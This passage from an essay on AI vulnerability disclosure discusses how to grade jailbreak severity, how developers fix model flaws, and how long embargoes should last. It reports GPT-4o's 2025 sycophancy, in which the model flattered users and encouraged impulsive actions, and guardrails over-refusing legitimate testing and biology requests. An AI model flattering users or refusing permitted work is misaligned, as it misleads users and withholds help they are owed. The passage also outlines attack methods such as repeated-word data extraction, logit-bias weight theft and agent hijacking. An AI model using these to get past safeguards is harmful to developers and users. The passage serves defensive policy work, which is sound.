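Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. It found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code that demonstrated the attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers little they couldn't already get. They are weaker evidence about what else the same technique might have unlocked in Fable 5. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

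The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, and Fable 5 returned the next day. As late as 26 June, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described the jailbreak's severity as contested.

Anthropic concluded that developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks were urgent, and governments had no agreed way to decide when to step in. A shared scale would have helped, because both sides would have known to check first whether weaker models could do the same thing. It probably wouldn't have kept Fable 5 online by itself, because nobody can do that comparison properly in 90 minutes and, according to Herrera and Nolan, the government already distrusted Anthropic over military contracts and over which foreign companies had access to Mythos.

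### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When the models returned, Anthropic promised to develop a common scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic soon published an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

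The grader scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or types of attack |
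| Ease of weaponisation | How easily someone who knows the technique can turn it into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeping it secret | Already public |

The grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level, but a jailbreak with zero capability gain gets CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

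The grader can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. Anthropic lists three possible reasons to raise it: an output dangerous enough on its own to need a response, a jailbreak that will take a long time to fix, and a combination with other unfixed problems that makes the risk much greater. An unfixable jailbreak can therefore get a higher grade, whereas under OpenAI's bounty rules the lack of a discrete fix counts against it.

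One of Anthropic's examples uses Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in a logging component that many Java programs use. It became public in December 2021. Suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and gets it to find Log4Shell in a company's software. The grader first scores capability gain, which is zero because every scanner already detects this vulnerability. The jailbreak is therefore CJS-0, even if it works on the first try and is widely available online.

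In early December 2021, by contrast, the same jailbreak would score high on capability gain, assuming no other tool or model could find Log4Shell, because it would reveal a severe vulnerability that defenders didn't know about. Its breadth score would be zero if the technique found only Log4Shell, and higher if it also worked on other vulnerabilities. Its weaponisation score would depend on how much skill and how many attempts it took. Its discoverability score would be zero if one trusted reporter had kept the technique secret, and the maximum if it was already public.

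After adding up the scores, the grader could still raise the level. Anthropic says a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software may need an urgent response even if the technique is narrow. The same model behavior would have helped an attacker far more in 2021 than it would today.

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools makes sense, since blocking information that every scanner already provides protects nobody. But it means that the capability gain score alone can decide the rating. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would probably have received CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything in the report. An official who believed that the technique could do more would have scored capability gain above zero and gone on to the other three axes. The two sides would still have disagreed, but about a more precise question.

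A jailbreak gets a higher discoverability score if its finder posts it online than if they report it privately and tell nobody else. This is fair as a measure of immediate danger, but if a lower grade also means a slower response, the scale gives an impatient finder a reason to publish. A low score may also understate the danger, since a vendor can't know whether somebody else has already discovered the same technique.

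A jailbreak that works on many companies' models creates another difficulty. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a different scoring system, from an AI bug bounty programme run by Mozilla, which gives up to ten points:

10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV and BM measure how widely the jailbreak works across vendors and models, and together contribute up to four points. The other six depend on how well it works across subjects and how dangerous the results are. Under Anthropic's scale, affecting more vendors could lower the grade, because each company could count its competitors' jailbroken models among the tools that attackers already have and say that its own model added nothing. The draft would be better if it told graders to compare a model only with what others can do without the same jailbreak.

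### Who should do the grading

The vendor has the best evidence for grading a report. It can run the prompt with its guardrails off, search its logs for earlier uses and test many variations in an afternoon. It also has a reason to grade low, because developers like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that companies often grade against criteria they don't publish, and that what one company treats as most serious may hardly interest another. A finder who gets a low grade can't tell whether the vendor has good evidence or is protecting its reputation.

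CNAS would give the job to the US government. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce the attacks and try them on models from across the industry. They would then grade each jailbreak on four axes of their own:

- universality, or the range of prompts it works on;
- depth, meaning whether it works only for one question or also in long conversations and agent tasks;
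- the danger of what it unlocks;
- how many people could obtain or reproduce it.

Trying each attack on many companies' models would answer the question that divided Anthropic and the government. The depth axis is also useful, since a jailbreak that survives a long agent task can do much more harm than one that produces a single bad answer. But a government is not necessarily a neutral grader. Months before the Fable 5 episode, the administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of its models. Anthropic would have had reason to doubt a severe grade from the same administration, however careful CAISI's engineers were.

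Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer an independent clearing house. It would take reports all year, grade them against a rubric that all the developers helped write, and notify every affected company at once. The developers would pay for the bounties, which could give them some influence, but the clearing house would at least not be grading its own product. Resilient Cyber prefers to have existing industry bodies maintain the grading scale, and favours AIVSS, a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities from the security non-profit OWASP. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of the AIVSS project.

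The vendor should give the first grade, using a published rubric, and begin work immediately if the grade is high. An outside body would be slower and have less access, and delay is most harmful for the most dangerous flaws. An independent expert could then hear appeals from finders who think their grade is too low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a company should need its leadership's approval to overrule the expert, and should publish how often it does so. This is less demanding than the appeals panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed, which could recognise a flaw over the vendor's objection, so developers may be more willing to accept it.

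The expert would still need the finder's complete log and a way to run the model. The US government is setting up a clearing house for vulnerabilities that, according to Axios, would probably handle jailbreak reports too. Anthropic has agreed to take part and to notify officials of significant jailbreaks. But if Anthropic alone decides which jailbreaks are significant, officials will not hear about any it grades too low.

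## What a fix can be and how long it takes

When RARLAB accepted the WinRAR report, its only sensible response was to correct the code and release a new version. A developer that accepts a report about its model has several responses to choose from. Some take effect within hours but stop little more than the reported prompt. Others take months, and the developer can't be sure beforehand that they will work.

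The table lists seven responses, roughly from fastest to slowest, with a time for each from a real case.

| Response | Time in a documented case | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Block an account or a string of text | Five days to widen an OpenAI filter, 2024 | Harmless requests containing the same text fail |
| Edit the system prompt | The same night, for ChatGPT in 2025 | The new instruction can change unrelated answers |
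| Restrict an API feature | Before the attack's publication, 2024 | Customers lose the feature |
| Roll back to an earlier version | About 24 hours, for ChatGPT in 2025 | Improvements in the newer version disappear too |
| Retrain a guardrail | Under three weeks, for Fable 5 in 2026 | More wrongly refused requests |
| Train the model further | Five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year | New flaws can appear and old ones can return |
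| Wait for the next model | Six months between two models | Users stay exposed in the meantime |

### Filters, bans and prompt edits

In 2023 researchers discovered that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, it would sometimes start producing text it had memorised during training. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* describes how they recovered several megabytes of this text, including a real email address and phone number, for about $200. They sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on 30 August and published it on 28 November.

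OpenAI responded by blocking the request. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported that ChatGPT now flagged it as a violation of the terms of service. By the time the paper came out, OpenAI was also filtering prompts that repeated one token many times, according to *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), an account of security research at Dropbox.

The block was incomplete. A writer for The Decoder tried the same request on GPT-3.5 through Microsoft's Azure service, and the model still repeated the word for a while before producing random text. The writer could not confirm that the text came from the training data. In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood found that repeating a phrase of two tokens got past OpenAI's own filter. GPT-3.5 reproduced a software manual, and GPT-4 produced a passage from Genesis. They reported this on 24 January. OpenAI asked for 90 days,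 but by 29 January its filter was blocking repeated phrases too.

This filter probably inconvenienced very few people, since hardly anyone needs a chatbot to read the same word thousands of times. Blocking the name of a common chemical would be much more disruptive, because chemistry students use it far more often than bomb makers do.

A developer can also ban the attacker's account, which leaves the flaw in place but makes it harder to develop an attack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several months of testing by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), for which OpenAI switched off account bans. Towards the end, the testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but they triggered many moderation flags while developing each one. OpenAI expects that an ordinary attacker would eventually be banned. Bans offer much less protection once somebody publishes a finished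 jailbreak, because the next user can open a new account and may succeed on the first try.

Editing the system prompt is nearly as quick. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided this was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. The edit did not affect other companies' products, because those companies write their own system prompts.

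A fault in the ordinary software around a model can be fixed quickly and completely. In July 2025, US government testers at CAISI found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. The testers combined these holes with an attack that hijacked the model, which let them take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. It has not described the fix, but closing the software holes would have stopped the attack even if the model remained as easy to hijack as before.

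### Restricting a feature or going back a version

Some attacks depend on a feature that the developer can remove. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that API customers could work out part of a model's secret weights by querying it. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the entire final layer of two of its older models for less than $20, and they deleted the data afterwards.

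The attack relied on a setting called logit bias, which lets a customer make chosen tokens more or less likely. It was much cheaper if the API also revealed the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs before the researchers published in March 2024. Carlini and colleagues list several possible defences, and each has a cost:

- Removing logit bias stops the attack, but customers use the setting to control the form of a model's output.
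- Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens also stops the attack, and keeps some of the setting's uses.
- Refusing requests that use logit bias and probabilities together leaves both features available separately, but only makes the attack about ten times more expensive.
- Adding random noise to the output can prevent the attack, but may make the model less useful.
- Limiting the number of queries means tracking them across all accounts, which creates a privacy risk.

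The researchers also devised versions of the attack that needed no probabilities, at a higher cost. They say the changes OpenAI and Google made prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Making it more expensive is a reasonable response to an attack that takes millions of queries, because a large enough increase can push the price above what the stolen information is worth. It would be a strange way to patch WinRAR, where one working exploit is enough.

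Rolling back a model is simpler, if the earlier version didn't have the flaw. OpenAI began restoring the previous GPT-4o on Monday 28 April, the day after it edited the system prompt. The rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Users also lost any benefit from the withdrawn update's work on memory and fresher data. OpenAI announced the rollback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* while it was still testing longer-term fixes.

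A rollback rarely helps with a jailbreak. The flattery was new in April 2025, but most jailbreaks exploit weaknesses that earlier versions share, and older models are often easier to break.

### Retraining a guardrail

A developer can retrain a guardrail on new attacks and replace it without changing the main model's weights. *SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails, describes this as the main advantage of guardrails over retraining the model, because the model keeps its original abilities.

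In June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier in response to Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5. The classifier was ready within 18 days of Anthropic taking the model offline, and it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model might give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The training may have taken much less than 18 days, since Anthropic was also reviewing the evidence during that time.

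The drawback of the new classifier was more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Because of the margin, a small classifier failure usually lets through something harmless. Anthropic says that every Fable 5 jailbreak reported up to that point, including Amazon's, was a minor failure of this kind. By that account, the new classifier mostly restored the margin.

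Wide margins interfere with legitimate work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in a newsletter from DeepLearning.AI, describes independent testers who could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, every task went to the weaker model. The biology classifiers also blocked too much, and Anthropic loosened them in August, about two months after launch. This reduced the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by 85%, according to *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. A developer can add a restriction in days and then need months to find out which parts were unnecessary.

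Guardrails also take computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier generation of classifiers increased the computing power a model needed by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. On a service with ten million requests a day, that would be 38,000 refusals a day. The paper's newer system reduces both the added computing and the refusals.

### How much one example can teach

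Ideally, a developer could retrain a guardrail on one reported jailbreak and stop all similar ones. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this is possible for six known types of jailbreak, assuming that the developer had seen only one successful example of each. A language model wrote up to a thousand imitations of each example, asking for other harmful things in the same style. The researchers used these imitations and harmless requests to build five defences for three models.

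The best defence was a retrained guardrail. On average, it reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same six types by 99.6%. The researchers also tested it on a variant of each type that they had kept out of the training data, made for example by adding a disguise or using a different code. It reduced the success rate of these variants by 93.6%.

When the researchers trained the guardrail on all the imitations, about 1.3% of attacks succeeded across both kinds of test, compared with about 12% when they used only the original examples. Another defence used a language model to write text patterns that match the attacks, much like a list of forbidden strings. It also worked very well against the original types of attack, but its effectiveness fell much more than the guardrail's against the variants.

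These results are impressive for a single example, but the remaining few percent can matter. If a variant used to work half of the time, a 93.6% reduction would leave a success rate of 3.2%, and an attacker who made twenty independent tries would still have a 48% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer is monitoring the account, it would have twenty chances to notice the attacker, which is a large improvement.

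The experiment was also easier for the developer than a real case would be. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise successful attacks afterwards. They acknowledge that people who know how the defence works might design attacks around it, and that rapid response may be inadequate when a single harmful answer can do great damage. The guardrail refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, but its training data included harmless requests from the same collection used for testing. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 suggests that false alarms are a bigger problem in practice.

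Later results are mixed. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) trained a defence on some kinds of attack, tested it on others, and found that how well the training carried over depended heavily on the kind of attack. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a guardrail that keeps updating itself, detected 93.9% of attacks from more than ten families. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers can corrupt the data used to retrain guardrails in rapid response, making them block harmless requests or miss attacks they should recognise. Anthropic uses rapid response in its own safeguards.

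Developers therefore have to keep retraining. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections to stop its models from helping with weapons, it said it expected people to discover new jailbreaks and planned to detect them and keep improving its defences.

### Why retraining the model is not a patch

A developer can also train the model itself to refuse the reported request. The training then applies wherever people use the model, including in products that have no guardrail. But refusals are spread across the weights, so training can only make a refusal more likely on prompts similar to those used in training. For example, a jailbreak that worked 30% of the time might work 2% of the time afterwards, while a reworded version might still work 10% of the time.

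The same weights also produce the model's answers to everything else. OpenAI updates a model by training it on good responses, then rewarding it for responses that score well on measures such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April 2025 update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery.

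OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. It has since added one. A developer that retrains a model to stop a jailbreak runs a similar risk, because it can only catch the side effects it thinks to test for.

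Old flaws can come back for the same reason. Nothing in the weights protects a correction from later changes, so training for a different purpose can weaken it. Curl's maintainers can check their code to confirm that an old fix is still there, but a model's developer has to rerun the old attacks after every update. This is why Cattell and colleagues wanted vendors to keep the samples from successful flaw reports.

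Training can also hide a flaw without removing it. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT appeared to reveal almost no memorised text under the standard tests, but revealed it about 150 times more often when given a repeated-word prompt. OpenAI had trained the model not to recite its training data, but the data was still in the weights. Anyone who retested this fix with only the standard tests would have concluded that it worked.

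Some training methods meant to make models much more robust have also failed quickly. Peng and colleagues mention one leading method that people publicly broke within hours of its release.

Even when further training helps, it is slow. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o between May 2024 and the end of April 2025, or about one every two to three months. A company could rush out an update to fix a dangerous flaw, but it would then have less time to test the update for new ones.

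### Waiting for the next model

A developer may decide to leave a flaw alone until it releases a new model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares two models released six months apart. Xander Davies's team at UK AISI broke the first in about ten minutes with an attack it already knew, but took over seven hours to break the second. Davies calls this a rough measure, but a difference of about forty times is large even so.

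Developers cannot count on jailbreaks going away as models become more intelligent. In a competition that UK AISI ran with the security company Grey Swan, models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. Davies attributes the large gains in resistance to deliberate work by developers, such as separate classifiers and extra safety training. That work was very uneven across subjects. Jailbreaking one model took about five hours for requests about biological weapons, but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A finder whose jailbreak concerns a subject the developer has not prioritised may see little improvement in the next model.

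By the time of that talk, in December 2025, his team had broken every model it had tried. More recent models have also been broken. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They also report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

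### Three meanings of "fixed"

In November 2023, OpenAI's filter stopped the reported repeated-word prompt, so OpenAI could truthfully have called the problem fixed. Two months later, Breitenbach and Wood extracted memorised text with a slightly different prompt. OpenAI then blocked that prompt too, but the memorised text stayed in the model because a filter cannot remove it.

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* uses an example from ordinary software to distinguish patching an exploit from fixing a vulnerability. Some badly written websites let an attacker type a database command into a form and have the database run it. The owner can patch one exploit by installing a filter that rejects any input containing the words "drop table", a command that deletes data. Other commands still work until a programmer fixes the vulnerability by changing how the website handles input.

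Guardrails that stop a whole family of attacks fall somewhere in between, so it helps to distinguish three meanings of "fixed". These meanings can differ when the fault is partly in ordinary code, as with the booking assistant that reveals other customers' bookings.

| What the vendor has stopped | Memorised text in ChatGPT | The booking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The reported example | The filter rejects one repeated word | The guardrail catches the researcher's exact wording |
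| Its variants | The filter also rejects repeated phrases and other prompts with the same effect | The guardrail catches most reworded versions |
| The underlying cause | The model no longer contains the memorised text | The booking search returns only the signed-in customer's records |

The agency can remove the cause of its leak in an afternoon. OpenAI would have had to train a new model in a way that avoided memorisation, and every model the researchers had studied memorised something.

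These meanings also help make sense of a disagreement about jailbreaks. Google says that fixing them takes long-term work, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave think a few examples can be enough to block a whole class. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* also quotes Google's view that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues".

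Google is right about the cause. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and Davies' results don't suggest otherwise. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right about known families of attack, as the Rapid Response experiment and the Fable 5 classifier both show. OpenAI and UK AISI also worked quickly in 2025. They met about once a week from May to August, and more than a dozen detailed reports led to changes in OpenAI's products, rule enforcement and classifiers. UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end.

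A new family of attacks can still get past a guardrail trained on the old ones. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested a leading guardrail on 300 jailbreak prompts of three kinds it had not seen in training, and concluded that such guardrails need continual updates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* likewise identifies two kinds of attack that could evade the previous generation of classifiers. The developer can probably block each new family quickly, but only after seeing an example. This is a good argument for accepting detailed jailbreak reports, which supply those examples.

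### Which meaning should permit publication

Under a fix-then-publish rule, somebody has to decide which of the three counts as a fix. Blocking only the reported example is not enough, because a description of a jailbreak may already give readers most of the attack, and they can try ten rewordings in ten minutes.

Finders usually can't reasonably expect a fix to remove the cause. If they had to wait until models stopped memorising text or became immune to jailbreaks, they might never publish anything. They can expect it when the cause is in ordinary code. The travel agency can repair its booking search, so the finder should not accept a better guardrail as the fix.

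For most flaws in a model, the best test of a fix is whether it blocks variants of the reported example, although nobody can list every variant. The vendor can test the fix on variants it kept out of the training data, and the finder can also hold a few back, as Transluce sometimes does. The vendor should then announce how often the held-back variants still work, based on enough tries to support the figure. If most of them still work, the fix has blocked only the reported example.

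This test can't set a deadline by itself, because a vendor could keep improving its guardrail indefinitely. Finders still need a date after which they can publish, and Project Zero has stopped tying publication to a fix even for software.

The ChatGPT case shows that publishing before the cause is fixed can be useful. The researchers published after 90 days, while the model still contained the memorised text, and explained that the filter did not solve the underlying problem. Breitenbach and Wood built on that paper when they found the gap in the filter, and OpenAI closed it within five days of their report. Breitenbach and Wood had been studying repeated text in prompts since April 2023, so they might have found the gap anyway. But if OpenAI had just announced that the problem was fixed, other researchers would have had less reason to check.

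## How long a flaw should stay secret

A finder who keeps a flaw secret gives the vendor time to fix it before attackers can read about it, but leaves users at risk in the meantime. Users can't switch off a feature they don't know is dangerous, and anyone else who finds the flaw can attack them without warning. The longer the vendor takes, the more time other people have to find it.

Simple arithmetic shows what the length of an embargo should depend on, and why the right length may be very different for an AI model than for WinRAR.

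### The arithmetic of an embargo

If other people find a given flaw at a constant rate of r per day, the chance that it stays secret for T days is e^(−rT), and the chance that someone else finds it in that time is 1 − e^(−rT).

The best-known estimate of r comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. It estimates that other people find and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret software flaws within a year, which makes r about 0.00016. The last column of the table uses a much higher, invented rate, at which somebody else finds half of all flaws within 90 days.

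| Length of embargo | Chance of failure at 5.7% a year | Chance of failure at 50% in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30 days | 0.5% | 21% |
| 60 days | 1.0% | 37% |
| 90 days | 1.4% | 50% |
| 180 days | 2.9% | 75% |

Suppose the vendor has no fix yet, and the finder has to decide whether to wait another day. Let S be the average harm per day once somebody else knows about the flaw but users don't. It is an average because some people who find a flaw are honest and do no harm. Let P be the harm per day after the finder publishes, when attackers can read about the flaw but users can protect themselves.

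On day T, the chance that somebody else already has the flaw is 1 − e^(−rT). Another day of secrecy therefore costs S × (1 − e^(−rT)) on average, and a day of publicity costs P. Waiting is better as long as

1 − e^(−rT) < P/S

The finder should therefore wait while the chance that somebody else has the flaw is smaller than P/S. Solving for T gives the longest embargo worth keeping:

T = −ln(1 − P/S) / r

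If publication does a quarter as much harm per day as a secret attacker would, the embargo is worth keeping for almost five years at RAND's rate, but for only 37 days at the faster rate. If publication does a tenth as much harm, the embargo is worth keeping for about 22 months at RAND's rate and 14 days at the faster one. If publication does at least as much harm as a secret attacker would, the finder should wait for the fix however long it takes.

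P depends heavily on what users can do with a warning. A company that learns of a prompt injection flaw can immediately turn off its agent's email tool, so P may be small. Nobody can protect themselves from a stranger who gets weapon instructions out of a chatbot, so for that kind of jailbreak P may well exceed S. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users in 2025, no attacker was involved and the harm was already happening. Publicity would have added almost nothing to that harm, so it would have been best to disclose the flaw without an embargo.

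### How often people find the same flaw

RAND's 5.7% figure comes from a private collection of more than 200 exploits dating from 2002 to 2016. People who stockpile exploits presumably prefer flaws that others will not find, so ordinary bugs may be rediscovered more often than this figure suggests.

RAND's data also don't fit a steady rate very well. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts RAND's measured risk for the first 90 days at under 1%, below the 1.4% in the table. (The VEP is the process by which the US government decides whether to keep a flaw secret.) According to CyberScoop, the figure over 14 years was 40%, whereas a steady 5.7% a year would give about 56%. Many of the flaws probably entered the collection partway through those 14 years, so others had less time to find them. According to RAND's slides in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Herr,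 Ablon and colleagues, the choice of interval can change the rate significantly.

Ablon and Bogart also estimated that about a quarter of exploits last no more than a year and a half, a much faster loss than 5.7% a year. Even if rediscovery caused all of that loss, someone else would find a given flaw within 90 days less than 5% of the time, so 90 days of secrecy was fairly safe for flaws like these.

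*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities reported to vendors, including ones in the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android phone system, to see how often two different parties reported the same one. It found a rediscovery rate of 12.7% overall, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. In both Chrome and Android, over 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

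About 13% of the Android flaws had a second finder within a month. If second finders had kept appearing at that rate, the share would have reached 34% after three months, but only 21.9% of the flaws ever had one. Some flaws are probably much easier to find than others, so the easy ones are found again sooner and the rest stay secret for longer. Fixes also reduce the number of second finders, because people stop reporting a flaw once the vendor has removed it.

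Heartbleed, a serious vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL, is a well-known example of a flaw that two parties found at nearly the same time. Herr and colleagues recount that it went unnoticed for about three years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security company discovered it within days of each other.

If most rediscovery happens early, the first weeks of an embargo are the most dangerous, and a quick mitigation helps more than ending the embargo a few days sooner. Both studies probably also missed rediscoveries by attackers, who have no reason to tell a vendor or the public what they have found, so the true rediscovery rates were probably higher by an unknown amount.

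AI tools have probably raised them further, since two people who run the same model on the same code may well find the same bug. Three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks in the autumn of 2026, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that find software vulnerabilities. (SoK, short for "systematization of knowledge", is a common label for survey papers, and the survey of guardrails mentioned earlier is a different one.) Linux kernel developers now ask people to treat a bug found with a language model as already public.

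Secrets can also leak. Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, wrote to the oss-security mailing list that the large number of reports was causing people to break embargoes by accident more often. Developers were also pasting embargoed reports into public AI services to help them write fixes. If his projects made reports public as soon as they arrived, the whole community could help fix the flaws.

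Stanley's colleagues gave him several reasons to keep embargoes. Some AI companies promise business customers that nothing they type will reach other customers. New data takes about six months to get into a public model, longer than the projects' 90-day maximum. Searching for bugs with AI also still takes time and money. He settled on reminding people to avoid embargoes unless they are necessary. That is sensible for minor bugs, and the model supports it, because every leak adds to r just as a second discovery does.

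### What a deadline does to the vendor

The calculation so far has left out the embargo's effect on the date of the fix. The vendor pays for the repair while its users suffer most of the harm, so a vendor under no pressure will usually take longer than its users would like. The threat of publication shifts some of that harm to the vendor, which will face angry customers if the fix is late.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues estimated that instant disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days, and the model can show whether that gain is worth the exposure. Take a vendor that would patch on day 100 if the flaw stayed secret and on day 71 if the finder published immediately. Immediate publication exposes users to 71 days of harm at rate P. Under secrecy, the expected number of days on which somebody else has the flaw before the patch is

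T − (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

With T at 100 days, this is about 0.8 days at RAND's rate and 30 days at the faster one. Immediate publication is therefore better only if S is nearly 90 times P at RAND's rate, or about 2.3 times P at the faster rate. If their estimate is roughly right, full disclosure is very hard to justify for a flaw that few others would find, but becomes a serious option when rediscovery is common.

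A deadline can bring some of the same benefit with less harm, because finders rarely have to publish an unpatched flaw when vendors believe they will, as Project Zero's record shows. Publishing may also do less good than threatening to. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an analysis of 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. The analysis found that releasing exploit code before a patch gave criminals a head start and did not make companies fix the problem more urgently.

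That result doesn't really contradict Arora and colleagues, who studied disclosure in general. It concerns working attack code and covers only flaws that attackers went on to use. Together, the two studies suggest that a finder should set a firm disclosure date but leave the exploit out of what they publish that day.

### The deadlines announced in November 2026

Project Zero calls its new policy "Full X", where X is the number of days between the report and publication. Silvanovich announced on 13 November that X would be 90 immediately, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028. Project Zero publishes on that day whether or not the vendor has a fix.

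Project Zero's old policy gave users an extra 30 days to install a patch before publishing a flaw's details. Project Zero dropped this because attackers with AI tools can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. If a vendor releases a patch on day 85, users will therefore have five days to install it before the details appear. For now, details of flaws patched early will come out later than they did under the old policy. After a patch on day 40, for example, they will appear on day 90 instead of day 70.

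Silvanovich also gives a practical reason. The team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer argue with vendors about whether each one is fixed. It will still track fixes and tell the public about missing ones, but whether a flaw has been fixed won't affect the disclosure date. The team has also ended the 14-day grace period. The remaining exceptions are for flaws that attackers are already using, flaws whose details are already public, and requests from the vendor to publish. Project Zero may still make rare exceptions for hardware, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

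Vendors had objected that an immediate cut would expose unfixed flaws while they were still improving their repair processes. They also worried that they would have to fix Project Zero's bugs ahead of more serious ones from other people, and that some vendors might decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. The gradual schedule responds to these worries, though it only postpones the problem of Project Zero's bugs taking priority over more serious ones.

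Anthropic followed three days later with new deadlines for the bugs it reports to other companies and to open-source projects. From 1 January 2027 it will allow 30 days for high- and critical-severity bugs and 45 days for the rest, instead of 90 for everything. If a project does not respond, it will bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It will negotiate a longer timetable for software that is hard to update and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. Its seven-day limit for flaws under active attack stays the same.

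Anthropic says the 90-day window assumed repairs at human speed and little rediscovery, and that it now sees a higher rate of rediscovery. It gives no figure, but the safe length of an embargo depends heavily on the size of the increase. If the rate has tripled since RAND's study, a 30-day embargo is about as safe as a 90-day one used to be. If somebody else now finds half of all flaws within 90 days, an equally safe embargo would last less than two days, which no vendor could meet.

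The two organisations disagree about severity. Silvanovich argues that it should not affect the deadline, because a severe bug is no more likely than a mild one to attract a second finder. The model is consistent with her argument, since doubling the severity doubles both P and S and leaves P/S unchanged. Anthropic's shorter deadline for severe bugs makes sense for a different reason, which is that it helps an overworked maintainer decide what to fix first. The organisations also disagree about what happens after a patch, since Anthropic will still wait 30 days before publishing full technical details.

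Both policies cover ordinary software bugs. Neither sets a deadline for a jailbreak or any other flaw in a model.

### What has happened to fixes and attacks

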